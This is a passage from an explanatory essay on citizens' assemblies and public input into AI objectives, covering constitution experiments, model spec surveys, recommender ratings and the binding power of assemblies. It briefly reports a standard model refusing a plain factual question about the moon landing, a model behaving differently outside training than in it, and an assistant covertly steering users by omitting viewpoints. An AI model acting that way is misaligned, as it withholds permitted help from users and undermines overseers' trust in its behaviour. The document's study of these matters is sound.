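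Three researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. This also removed any sign of how much people cared about each idea. The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful" into the principle about choosing the most respectful response. They did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict. If the friendliest answer is less objective, the outcome depends on the training process, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

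### What the public's model did differently

The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else identical. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

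The models performed almost equally well on tests of capability. The public's model scored 72.3% on general knowledge and the standard one 72.4%, and on school mathematics they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness. The harm scores differed by an amount equivalent to one model winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. It is hard to say which model did better on harm, because the paper's text and table label the score in opposite ways.

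The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, where the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. The public's model also directly answered some questions that the standard model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

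On a test of political opinions, the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of real Americans, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to take a political position. If so, it may have been following its constitution well, since the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the answers of such a chatbot will not closely match their own political opinions.

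These results fit the public's constitution, but they do not show that the model followed any particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to investigate it. The Huang experiment did show that changing the written principles can change a model's behaviour in a plausible direction without making it less capable.

Very little of the public's constitution is known to have reached a product. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from this research to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The principle encourages respect for disability rights. The company decided which of the public's ideas to use, and the participants had no vote.

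### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, often called model specs, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own Model Spec with public views, but it asked people to judge examples rather than write principles.

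For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI had earlier trained the model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

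Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern for users who hint at suicide without mentioning it.

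OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set some aside. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists reworded guidance on political content among the adopted changes. It also lists two requests that OpenAI did not adopt, one for political content tailored to particular audiences and one for erotica for adults.

OpenAI had reasons for caution. A participant who ranks four answers to one request cannot easily see that allowing such answers might also let someone run a mass campaign of targeted political persuasion. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. But participants overlooked these risks largely because of how the company designed the study. An assembly could have heard about the risks and then decided whether they justified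 a ban. Instead, only OpenAI's staff weighed the participants' wishes against the risks, and the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, still referred to collective alignment as one of the company's methods. It describes a process in which anyone at the company can propose changes and staff from many departments approve them. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. There was no clear sign of a second public survey by early December.

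### Public ratings of news stories

A written principle such as "show news of public importance" is hard to apply to thousands of new stories a day, because a recommender system needs a score for each one. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO gets its scores by polling thousands of people every day, through a mobile app, about the public value of programmes they have watched. It uses the results as a weight in its recommender, according to Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*.

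NPO hears only from people who chose to watch a programme. Meese and Herbertson want to ask a representative sample of Australians instead, including people who take little interest in news. Their plan has five steps:

1. Researchers collect every article that a popular news site, News.com.au, publishes in a month, with its headline, picture, author and date.
2. Software measures features of each headline, such as how emotional or surprising it is, how much it resembles clickbait, and how often people look up the names in it on Wikipedia.
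3. Software groups similar articles, and researchers draw a sample from every group.
4. Members of the public read a short description of the public interest and rate some of these articles, both for their interest to the reader personally and for their importance to society.
5. A model learns how the ratings relate to the headline features and to the raters' own backgrounds and civic attitudes. It then predicts scores for new articles, which a recommender can use to re-rank them.

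The public makes the judgements in the fourth step, but researchers define the public interest in the description, drawing partly on Australian law. They also choose the news site and the features. The operator of the recommender decides how much the score counts relative to predicted clicks, which again raises the problem of choosing a weight.

The fifth step probably carries the greatest risk of distorting people's judgements. Suppose raters see 400 articles and the model must score another 4,600. One of the unrated articles is headlined "Council delays vote on Elm Street clinic". The headline has no famous names and nothing surprising, so the model will give the article roughly the score that raters gave to other plain headlines about obscure subjects. If most of those concerned minor planning disputes, the clinic story will score low, even if nearly everyone who read it would have called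 it important. A model that used the full text might do better, but Meese and Herbertson rely on information that any reader can see so that the method will work with other collections of news.

An average rating can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a story 5 and the other half give it 1, it gets the same average as a story that everyone rates 3. Meese and Herbertson hope to deal with this by identifying groups with different civic priorities and producing several sets of scores. That would respect minority views, but someone would have to decide which scores apply to which readers.

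Meese and Herbertson presented the method at a conference in September 2025, before they had run the survey, so their paper contains no results, and they describe much of it as anticipatory. NPO's experience shows that a broadcaster can run a recommender partly on public ratings, but not that scores predicted from headlines would match what people think of the articles.

A citizens' assembly could fill the largest gap in the plan by writing the description of the public interest. Its members could spend a weekend deliberating over whether a football club's bankruptcy is of public importance, or whether a story matters less if it affects only one town. Thousands of other people could then use the description to rate articles in a survey, which would produce far more ratings than the assembly's 40 members could.

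### Models that vote

The food donation service mentioned earlier let models of individual people vote on who should receive each donation. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed the method, WeBuildAI, and published it in 2019. They built each model from one participant's choices between pairs of possible recipients, so the model could also rank recipients the participant had never considered.

In a Borda count with three options, each model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose a bakery donates 40 loaves, which could go to a nearby shelter, a food pantry in a poor district or a school. Models of three drivers rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. Models of two people from recipient organisations rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third.

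| | Points from three drivers' models | Points from two recipients' models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pantry | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| School | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The pantry gets the bread, although three of the five models rank the shelter first. A supporter of the Borda count would defend this result because no model ranks the pantry last, while two rank the shelter last. A driver might reply that the majority's first choice should have won.

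The result also depends on which options are available. If the school is closed that day, each model gives one point to whichever of the other two it ranks higher, and the shelter wins by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about the shelter or the pantry. Whoever decides which organisations are listed can therefore change the outcome by adding or removing one that has no chance of winning.

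Errors in the models can also change the result. Suppose one of the two people from recipient organisations would really have ranked the school first and the pantry second. The pantry would then have six points and tie with the shelter, so a single wrong prediction would have decided who gets the bread. Such mistakes are likely to be common. In the heart transplant study, the fitted weights mispredicted about a quarter of people's new choices. Errors may cancel out when hundreds of models vote, but not if every model lacks the same information. If the comparisons never mention whether an organisation has a freezer, no participant's model can take freezers into account.

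The developers choose those features and the voting rule. Someone must also decide how much weight each group gets. Otherwise, drivers could outvote recipients simply because more drivers took part. The WeBuildAI team asked participants what the weights should be.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends partly on the system. A constitution is the obvious way to guide a chatbot, while a feed needs scores and a donation service needs rankings. The methods also differ in how closely they follow what people decided, how easily outsiders can check them, and how much they use discussion.

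| Method | Main threat to people's intent | What outsiders can check | Where discussion helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | The model interprets broad words and settles conflicts between them | The text is easy to read, but only tests show whether the model follows it | Members can argue over wording and exceptions |
| Public ratings | Predicted scores may miss what made a story important | New raters can score a sample of the same stories | Members can define what raters should look for |
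| Voting models | Models mispredict people, and the voting rule affects the winner | Anyone with the rankings can recount a decision | Members can discuss cases before making comparisons |

Written principles preserve the most of what an assembly produces but need the most interpretation. People can rate or compare cases without knowing how the system works, but a participant who ranks a pantry above a school cannot add that the ranking holds only during term time.

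An assembly could combine the two by attaching judged examples to each principle. OpenAI's Model Spec does something similar, with short examples that show an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same request. Suppose members recommend that a feed show fewer posts that make people angry, except where the posts carry news of public importance. They could then mark which of 30 real posts fall under the exception. This would leave engineers less freedom to interpret "public importance", and members would probably discover that they disagree about what the phrase covers.

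Some disagreements will survive the discussion. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, and an underdetermined one would be left open on purpose until developers know where the system will operate. This would represent a divided assembly more faithfully than merging its views into one vague sentence, but it would not settle what a chatbot should say. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could present several views, use the majority's wording by default, or refer the matter to a human. They leave that choice to the people who train and run the system.

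### Letting members check the result

A model may not follow even a perfectly written principle after training. OpenAI says its models do not fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has published test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. But the same company writes the rules, trains the model and designs the test. *SpecEval* (2025) provides an outside check by testing models against their developers' published specifications.

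An assembly has an advantage over an outside researcher because its members know what they meant. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to keep some of their judgements secret from the engineers. Suppose members look at 200 pairs of posts and decide which post in each pair a feed should rank higher. An independent organisation gives the engineers 150 of the answers and withholds the other 50. It later finds that the new system agrees with the members on 40 of the 50 withheld pairs, while the old system agreed on 34.

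That is only weak evidence of progress. If both systems order 38 of the 50 pairs in the same way, only the other 12 can show which is better. The new system is right in nine of those and the old one in three. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The organisation would learn more by finding 50 pairs that the two systems order differently and asking members to judge those. It should also record how closely members agreed on each pair, because missing a judgement on which they split 21 to 19 is little evidence of a fault in the system.

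Withheld pairs can show whether a system copies particular judgements, but members may care more about the overall effect. Organisers could therefore show them complete outputs from the old and new systems side by side, such as a week of posts for the same user, without revealing which is which. Members should say which version better follows their recommendation and which they prefer. If they say the new feed follows the recommendation but prefer the old one, the engineers have done their job and the members may need to reconsider what they asked for.

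Anthropic's experiment did not include this step. The researchers recruited raters separately to compare the two models on helpfulness and harm. The people who had written the principles could have said whether the model was impartial in the way they intended, or whether it refused too many political questions.

Compliance with some principles is hard to judge from a handful of outputs. One rule in *SpecEval* forbids an assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out certain viewpoints. A single answer may omit an argument just because it is short, but if 90 of 100 answers on the same subject omit it, members have much better grounds for suspicion. They would need an independent analyst and access to enough of the system's outputs to find such patterns.

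Other effects, such as writers gaming a measure, appear only when people use the system. A company could run the new feed in one region for three months and then bring the members back for a weekend. Before the trial, at the end of their first session, members should write down what they expect, such as abuse reports falling by a fifth and local news reaching more people. Otherwise, the company could present almost any result as what the assembly wanted. If abuse reports fall but local news reaches fewer people, members can ask whether the engineers chose a poor measure of local news or whether the assembly's recommendation was at fault.

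A second session costs more, and some members will not return. Those who do may have changed their minds, so organisers should first ask them to repeat some of their earlier judgements. If members reverse 15 of 50 judgements, a system that disagrees with 10 of the original 50 may match those judgements about as consistently as the members themselves do. The company must also keep the system unchanged between the trial and the full launch, or test it again, because otherwise it will launch a different system from the one members approved.

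## What happens to recommendations after delivery

The operator decides whether to launch a new feed, so a feed can pass every test an assembly's members set and still never reach users. The sixth premise requires the operator to carry out what members decide. Few assemblies have asked an operator to change an AI system, so most of the evidence comes from governments that received assemblies' advice on other subjects, particularly climate policy.

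### Why adoption is hard to measure

Suppose an assembly recommends that a benefits agency delay at most 20 honest claimants for each extra false claim its software catches. The agency delays 39 when members meet and 25 a year later. It can say that it has adopted most of the recommendation, having made 14 of the 19 points of reduction members wanted, but a critic can say that it has rejected the recommendation, because members set a limit and the agency still exceeds it.

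Now suppose that, before the assembly met, the agency had already planned to get down to 30. The assembly then accounts for a reduction of five at most, and perhaps for none of it if a court criticised the checks in the same year. Comparing only the recommendation with the final figure would overlook the possibility that the plan and the court's criticism explain the reduction.

Governments tend to be generous when they count the recommendations they have adopted. Berlin's government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the 47 recommendations from a climate assembly. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, traced the recommendations and found that only two had changed a decision. According to a Scottish Parliament briefing, the Scottish Government had already announced many of the actions it included in its 2021 response to the Citizens' Assembly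 of Scotland.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. The systematic review *Deliberation and Policy-Making* found that they use three tests: whether decisions match the recommendations, whether policymakers considered them, and whether the assembly led to structural change. An agency that debates the limit of 20 for a month and then keeps it at 39 passes the second test but fails the first.

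The date of the count affects the total too. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) points out that some effects take much longer to appear than people expect, so evaluators should state the period they cover. A later count can also be lower, since an operator may drop a measure after a few years.

The most encouraging figure comes from an OECD study that DemocracyNext's founders worked on. DemocracyNext reports that public authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the cases with clear evidence. Those cases may be unusually successful, because an authority that has acted on its assembly's advice has more reason to publish what it did. The figure also does not show how much the authorities would have done without the assemblies.

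### What happened to 571 proposals in Spain

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 public participation processes in 25 Spanish municipalities. The processes took place between 2007 and 2011 and were participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and workshops, not assemblies chosen by lot. In 2014, the researchers checked what had happened to the proposals, using official records, press reports and 162 interviews. They left out 40 other proposals because key informants contradicted each other about the outcome.

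The municipalities had carried out 35% of the proposals in full and about 31% partly or in a modified form. Most processes had mixed results. The municipalities carried out all the sampled proposals in full from only four processes, and none from only three.

Font and colleagues then estimated how different features affected a proposal's chance of full implementation.

| Feature | Chance with it | Chance without it |
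|---|---|---|
| Full support from the governing party and the responsible civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail completely than cheap ones. Outside funding improved a proposal's chances, as did a well-run process with facilitators, outside consultants and good information. The municipality's size and wealth made no clear difference.

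Municipalities mostly chose proposals they already liked and could afford. Font and colleagues think the municipalities would probably have carried out many of these without any public participation. The researchers also warn that they may have overstated the success rate, because the worst-run processes left no records and many of their informants worked for the municipalities. A proposal's success may also have led some officials to remember having supported it.

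A proposal that a platform stop rewarding posts for the comments they attract would have most of the features that predict failure. It would challenge existing practice, cost money and probably annoy staff whose targets depend on comments. Participatory budgeting does better partly because the authority has already agreed to let residents decide how to spend a fixed sum. A platform could try something similar by deciding in advance how much viewing time it is prepared to lose and letting assembly members choose changes within that limit.

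### What six climate assemblies changed

Pfeffer and his colleagues applied a stricter test to six European climate assemblies. For each of 488 recommendations, they asked what the government would have done if the assembly had never met. They drew on more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys, including some with ministry officials who worked on the policies. About two-thirds of the recommendations were more ambitious than existing policy, so governments had many chances to do something new.

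| Assembly | Political backing | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| France | The president promised to pass proposals on "without filter" | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin | Began as a citizens' initiative, and mainly one minister used it | 2 (4%) |
| Austria | The government set it up, but the coalition partners disagreed about it | 1 (1%) |
| Germany | A civil society project with no official role | 0 |
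| Scotland | Parliament initiated it, not the government | 0 |
| United Kingdom | Parliament commissioned it without government support | 0 |

Outside France, only three of more than 300 recommendations had a demonstrable effect. The evidence was too thin or contradictory to judge another 13% of the 488 recommendations, so the true number that had an effect may be somewhat higher. Governments or parliaments had ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no effect. The rest added little to what those bodies were already doing or planning.

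The successful recommendations mostly added something substantial to an existing plan or sped it up. A few introduced new ideas or broke a deadlock between ministries. Pfeffer found no recommendation that stopped a government plan or fundamentally changed a government's position. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants an assembly to change a system's objective, since a company that ranks posts by engagement would have to stop its current plan and fundamentally change its position.

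The Spanish success rate looks much higher partly because Font and colleagues counted any proposal that was carried out, whether or not public participation caused it. The Spanish proposals were also smaller. One plan included a walking trail from a castle, while assembly members in Austria wanted to retrofit every home by 2030. WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* also found that climate assemblies had more influence locally than nationally.

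Recent reviews agree that political commitment is important. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 articles on climate and energy and studies cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. It concludes that mini-publics need strong links to politicians and a clear purpose. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* draws on 66 studies from 24 countries, and its organisers stress that results depend on design, government commitment and follow-up. An assembly's advice is therefore most likely to fail when the AI system's operator is reluctant to act, which is also when an assembly is most useful.

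### Ireland's politicians wanted help

Political conditions were unusually favourable for the Irish assembly's recommendation on abortion. According to Pfeffer, many politicians already thought the law had to change but feared a backlash from voters. The assembly let them share responsibility with a group of well-informed citizens. The referendum then gave the final decision to the whole electorate.

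A recommendation put to a referendum can still fail. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of 160 people in British Columbia, Canada, proposed a new voting system. Most voters supported it in the referendum, but the government required 60% support, and the proposal fell just short.

The Irish assembly also considered climate change, and O'Grady (2020) credits it with a government plan to quadruple the carbon tax by 2030. This result is weaker than the one on abortion, because later governments would have to keep raising the tax, while a successful referendum settled the constitutional question at once.

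Company executives are sometimes in a similar position to the Irish politicians. Whatever a platform does about misleading posts will anger somebody, so its executives may be glad to say that ordinary users made the choice. They have less reason to want users to choose a ranking formula, because few users know its weights and the company profits from the existing ones.

### Competing counts of the French convention

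The French Citizens' Convention for Climate followed the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members worked for nine months and approved 149 measures. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals unfiltered to parliament or a referendum, and later committed to following up on 146 of them. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021) says the original promise looked increasingly doubtful.

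*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and another 51% in a modified form. Critics can therefore say that the government kept its promise for only 20% of the measures, while supporters can say that it acted on 71%. Pfeffer's figure of 33% is the share of recommendations that changed a decision. If both studies are right, the government carried out at least 38% of the recommendations in some form without clear evidence that the convention made the difference.

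Averchenkova and colleagues published their study through the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies, whose members have an interest in showing that assemblies work. But Pfeffer, who is much more critical of assemblies in general, also found that the French one had a large effect. Both studies contradict the popular view that the government shelved the proposals.

Legal and technical experts probably helped by working with members to turn ideas into measures that the government could adopt. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government responded better to detailed recommendations. Detail also makes it easier to see when somebody has weakened a recommendation. If members ask a company to halve the weight on predicted comments by 1 March, anyone who can see the weights can check whether it did. An assembly on a feed would need engineers to help draft its recommendations, as the convention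 needed lawyers.

According to *Deliberating on climate action*, the convention's organisers strongly emphasised consensus and left little room for dissent. The final list of proposals may therefore have suggested more agreement than there was among members. Members also decided that a carbon tax, the subject of the original protests, was too divisive to propose, so a count of adopted proposals doesn't show that they avoided it.

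The French convention had several advantages besides the lawyers who helped draft its proposals. Its budget was almost ten times that of Climate Assembly UK (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). President Macron had staked his reputation on it and told the government to draft a law based on its proposals, and journalists, campaigners and the opposition watched closely to see what he would do. Because there is only one such case, nobody can separate the effect of the lawyers from that of Macron's promise or the publicity.

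The government was still selective. It preferred incentives to regulation and often weakened the proposals it accepted. Giraudet (2022), who led a team that observed the convention, calls for firmer commitments about how a government will follow up on an assembly's proposals.

The promise also raised expectations that the government did not meet. Of the six climate assemblies, the French one had by far the greatest effect and attracted by far the most public discontent. The Living Library's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* describes an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Using a body of this kind tended to increase political support, compared with an ordinary political decision, if the government adopted all its recommendations, but reduced support if the government adopted none. A cautious company might therefore decide to ask only questions whose likely answers it already accepts.

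### Joint drafting in Paris

Paris tries to settle disagreements before the final vote. The city has had a permanent citizens' assembly with a formal role in the council's rules since 2021. Claudia Chwalisz describes how the assembly wrote a bill on homelessness in an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Members began with 43 ideas and went through them at three workshops with politicians and city officials, who could explain what the city was already doing, which ideas would work better together and which needed changing. The resulting bill contained 20 measures. Members approved it unanimously, and the city council adopted it in July 2024.

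The council formally adopted every measure, but members may not have got everything they first wanted. Some of the 43 ideas survived as parts of other measures, and others may have disappeared because an official objected. The French government weakened proposals after the national convention had published them, so the public could see the difference, but in Paris much of the bargaining took place earlier. To judge how much members gave up, outsiders would need a list showing what happened to each idea and who asked for the change.

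Early bargaining has benefits. An official who says that a plan needs 200 more shelter beds gives members a chance to find the money or change the plan, which they wouldn't have if a written rejection came six months later. Opposition parties could attend all the plenary sessions, which may have helped the bill survive the vote. Chwalisz also reports that some city departments at first doubted that ordinary people could improve on their work, but have begun to change their approach.

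She founded an organisation that promotes assemblies, and her account relies heavily on the assembly's secretary general. The most useful evidence would show whether the city has carried out the measures. The city promised to review progress after a year, in July 2025, but the results are hard to find. The record therefore shows that the council passed the bill, but not yet whether it has helped people who sleep on the street.

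A company that copied the Paris method would have to include its engineers in the assembly's meetings. The engineers could stop members from asking for something impossible, but they could also dismiss an unwelcome change to the ranking formula as impossible, and few members could tell whether that was true. Paris officials had less opportunity to do this because other politicians, charities and newspapers know a good deal about how a city runs its shelters.

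### Canada's proposals on online platforms

The Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression come closest to addressing recommender systems. Over three years from 2020, 90 Canadians chosen by lot considered harmful content, disinformation and the duties of online platforms. They made more than 70 recommendations, including an independent regulator, an ombudsperson to handle complaints, and rules requiring platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank content. They also called for independent auditors to check that ranking systems do not disproportionately amplify disinformation, hate speech or extremist material.

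The recommendations were addressed to the government, so they could change platforms' feeds only if parliament passed a law and the platforms complied with it. Peter MacLeod, who chaired the assemblies, wrote in his essay for Barry and colleagues that the government's Online Harms Act drew heavily on the first assembly's work, particularly on platform accountability, protection for users and transparency. The bill died with all other unfinished legislation when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued parliament in January 2025. MacLeod wrote that the next government would have to decide whether to revive it.

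It is also hard to know how much of the bill came from the assemblies. An expert commission worked alongside them and made its own recommendations, which members of the final assembly reviewed. The government had already been trying to regulate platforms, and critics had rejected an earlier plan. Comparing drafts of the bill from before and after the assemblies, and interviewing the officials who wrote them, might help separate these influences. MacLeod does not attempt this in his account, and as chair he is not a neutral judge.

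If the law had passed, it might have forced companies to act whether or not they liked the recommendations. But most of the proposals were safeguards, which would have let Canadians see and challenge a ranking formula while leaving companies to choose its weights.

### Meta's metaverse forum

In December 2022, Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared spaces in virtual reality). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, in 23 languages. They considered 56 proposals, and the main issue was how far a platform's owner should intervene in private, members-only spaces.

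Support for giving owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59% to 71%. When a space had repeated problems, 78% of participants wanted its creator to take a course on moderation, and 85% wanted users to get a warning when they entered. They were less willing to impose severe penalties, and only 43% wanted the owner to remove such a space. At the end, 79% were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

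Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in one product change. The company added mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for people who create public worlds on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. Participants had discussed public spaces too, so the tool may well reflect what they said. But the main question was about private spaces, which this change does not address. On its page about the forums, Meta does not say whether it introduced the courses or warnings, or what it decided about video.

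The evidence connecting the participants' recommendations to mute assist is Meta's own statement. Stanford's report covers what participants thought, not what the company did afterwards, and no public study has examined Meta the way Pfeffer examined the six governments. Pfeffer was able to compare laws and ministry papers from before and after an assembly and interview the officials who wrote them. An outsider would need Meta's product plans from before December 2022 to find out whether its engineers were already working on mute assist.

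Even if the forum did lead to the tool, this would be an easy test of Meta's willingness to follow public advice. Harassment drives people away from virtual worlds, so reducing it is probably good for business. In the 2022 climate pilot, too, the option participants preferred was close to what Facebook was already doing.

Meta promises to publish updates on what each forum has changed. Its March 2026 update listed no results from the industry-wide forum on AI agents held in November 2025. By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that any of the forum's other five companies, which included PayPal and Microsoft, had changed a product because of it. Meta points out that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so some effects may come later. But PayPal, for instance, could already say whether its agents ask for a person's approval before sending money, and whether they did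 so before the forum.

Changes to AI companies' written rules are somewhat easier to trace. Anthropic and OpenAI published what they had taken from their public consultations. Outsiders can compare the old text with the new, but they have to take the company's word for why it changed.

### When the objective earns the money

An assembly might make two recommendations to a platform that earns $10 billion a year from advertising. The first is to build a better tool for muting abuse, which would cost $20 million. The second is to halve the weight on predicted comments, which engineers expect would cut the time people spend on the platform by 5%. If advertising income fell in proportion, the second change would cost the company $500 million a year.

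The company builds the tool and keeps the weight, so it can truthfully announce that it has adopted half of the assembly's recommendations. But it has given up less than 4% of the $520 million that members asked it to forgo in the first year. Counting recommendations hides this, so a fair report on a company's response should show the cost of each one.

Public bodies also have to worry about money. A benefits agency that delays fewer honest claimants will pay out more on false claims, and the Spanish municipalities often rejected expensive proposals. But unlike the agency, a platform that sells advertising earns more by taking up more of people's time, and its managers answer mainly to shareholders rather than to politicians whom voters can remove. The members' recommendation would cost the company money every year it remained in force, so each new manager would have a reason to reverse it.

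The conflict is sometimes less severe. People may leave a platform that constantly makes them angry, and advertisers may not want to appear next to insults. Halving the weight on comments could therefore reduce viewing time this year but increase it over five years. Companies already demote clickbait even though it attracts clicks. If a long trial showed that the change paid for itself, the company might adopt it willingly, though it would then be hard to credit the assembly alone.

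A stronger test would use a recommendation that would disadvantage the company and that it had no plans to follow. Before the assembly meets, the company could give an independent auditor a dated copy of its plans for the feed. Afterwards, the auditor could compare these plans with what the company did and publish the differences.

Published weights would not be enough to show whether a company had changed them because an assembly asked it to. For example, an outsider could see if X had halved the weight on comments a month after an assembly's request. But X often adjusts its weights with no assembly involved, so the change could easily be a coincidence. Only the company's earlier plans would help to show whether it was.

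## Binding power, revision and the people who were not chosen

A company that adopts an assembly's recommendation can usually drop it a month later. An assembly sets an objective, rather than just suggesting one, only if the operator gives up some power and cannot easily take it back. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5, called the Democracy Levels, to measure how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, has handed to a democratic process. The scale was inspired partly by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

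### From advice to self-government

At level 0, the authority decides alone. At level 1, it asks for advice when it likes, chooses the question, and interprets the answer as it sees fit.

At level 2, the process must produce a finished decision, such as a rule that staff can apply as written. The decision takes effect by default, and the authority can amend or veto it only through a procedure or on grounds that the authority set in advance. At level 3, the authority has no veto and must carry out any decision within the remit unless the decision is found infeasible through an agreed procedure, for example for technical or legal reasons.

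At level 4, the authority also gives up control over timing, because a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met. At level 5, democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how to hold such processes.

The table applies the scale to the weight a feed gives to predicted comments and to hospital triage software that decides which patients come first.

| Level | Feed | Hospital |
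|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers set the weight | Managers and doctors set the rule |
| 1 | An assembly wants arguments rewarded less, and the company decides what to do | A jury wants pain to count for more, and the hospital decides what to do |
| 2 | The assembly halves the weight, but the board has 30 days to veto this and publish its reasons | The jury sets how many months of waiting equal one step on the pain scale, but the medical director may veto an unsafe rule |
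| 3 | The company must halve the weight unless an independent engineer finds this impossible | The hospital must apply the rule unless it is unlawful or the software cannot |
| 4 | A new assembly meets whenever the company replaces its prediction model | A new jury meets whenever any group's average wait rises by a fifth |
| 5 | Bodies chosen by lot decide what triggers an assembly and how it works | Bodies chosen by lot do the same for juries |

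From level 2 upwards, members have to write something that engineers can use directly, so "reward arguments less" is too vague. An operator can use different levels for different decisions. It can also make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years, which might persuade a company that fears losing advertising income to accept it.

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution at level 1. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, accept and reject the public's statements. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, operates at level 4 on individual posts and at level 1 when it gives advice on policy. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a company can reach a high level by giving power to a body that is not democratic.

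By the same test, OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec and the Snohomish assembly belong at level 1. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in June (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and that assembly would most likely belong at level 1 too. The stricter version of the Belfer Center's plan for Facebook would have reached level 3. No company is known to have let an assembly make binding decisions about an AI system's objectives.

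East Belgium's council fits the scale badly. Its members start assemblies and choose most of their topics, a power from the top of the scale, but parliament can refuse the assemblies' recommendations. The power to choose topics may still be worth more than a binding decision on a minor question. A company could reach level 3, for example, by letting an assembly choose the wording of its warning labels.

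### What could bind a company?

Ovadya and colleagues distinguish an operator's commitment to follow a decision from its technical and legal ability to bind itself. A chief executive may sincerely promise to obey an assembly and then be replaced by someone who may not keep that promise.

A company could sign a contract with an independent trust and agree to pay a penalty if it ignores the assembly. The penalty has to exceed what the company would gain by breaking the contract. If halving the weight on predicted comments would cost a platform $500 million a year, a penalty of $100 million a year would be cheaper than complying. The trust would also need to inspect the ranking system to prove a breach. It could hold a digital key required to change the weight, although engineers could get round this by adding a new signal that rewards much the same posts.

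A company's charter, which sets out who controls it, is harder to change than a promise. An essay published by Democracy Without Borders suggests that a global citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. An assembly with 5 votes on a board of 15 would need allies to win any vote. An assembly that replaced the board would have to oversee the whole company, a much broader job than the narrow tasks Bagg thinks suit members chosen by lot. A charter could instead give the assembly a veto over one matter, such as ranking weights, and require the assembly's consent to any change in that veto.

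One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public own governing stakes in powerful AI companies. The public's shares could then be used to vote against managers who ignored an assembly, but somebody, probably a government, would have to cast those votes.

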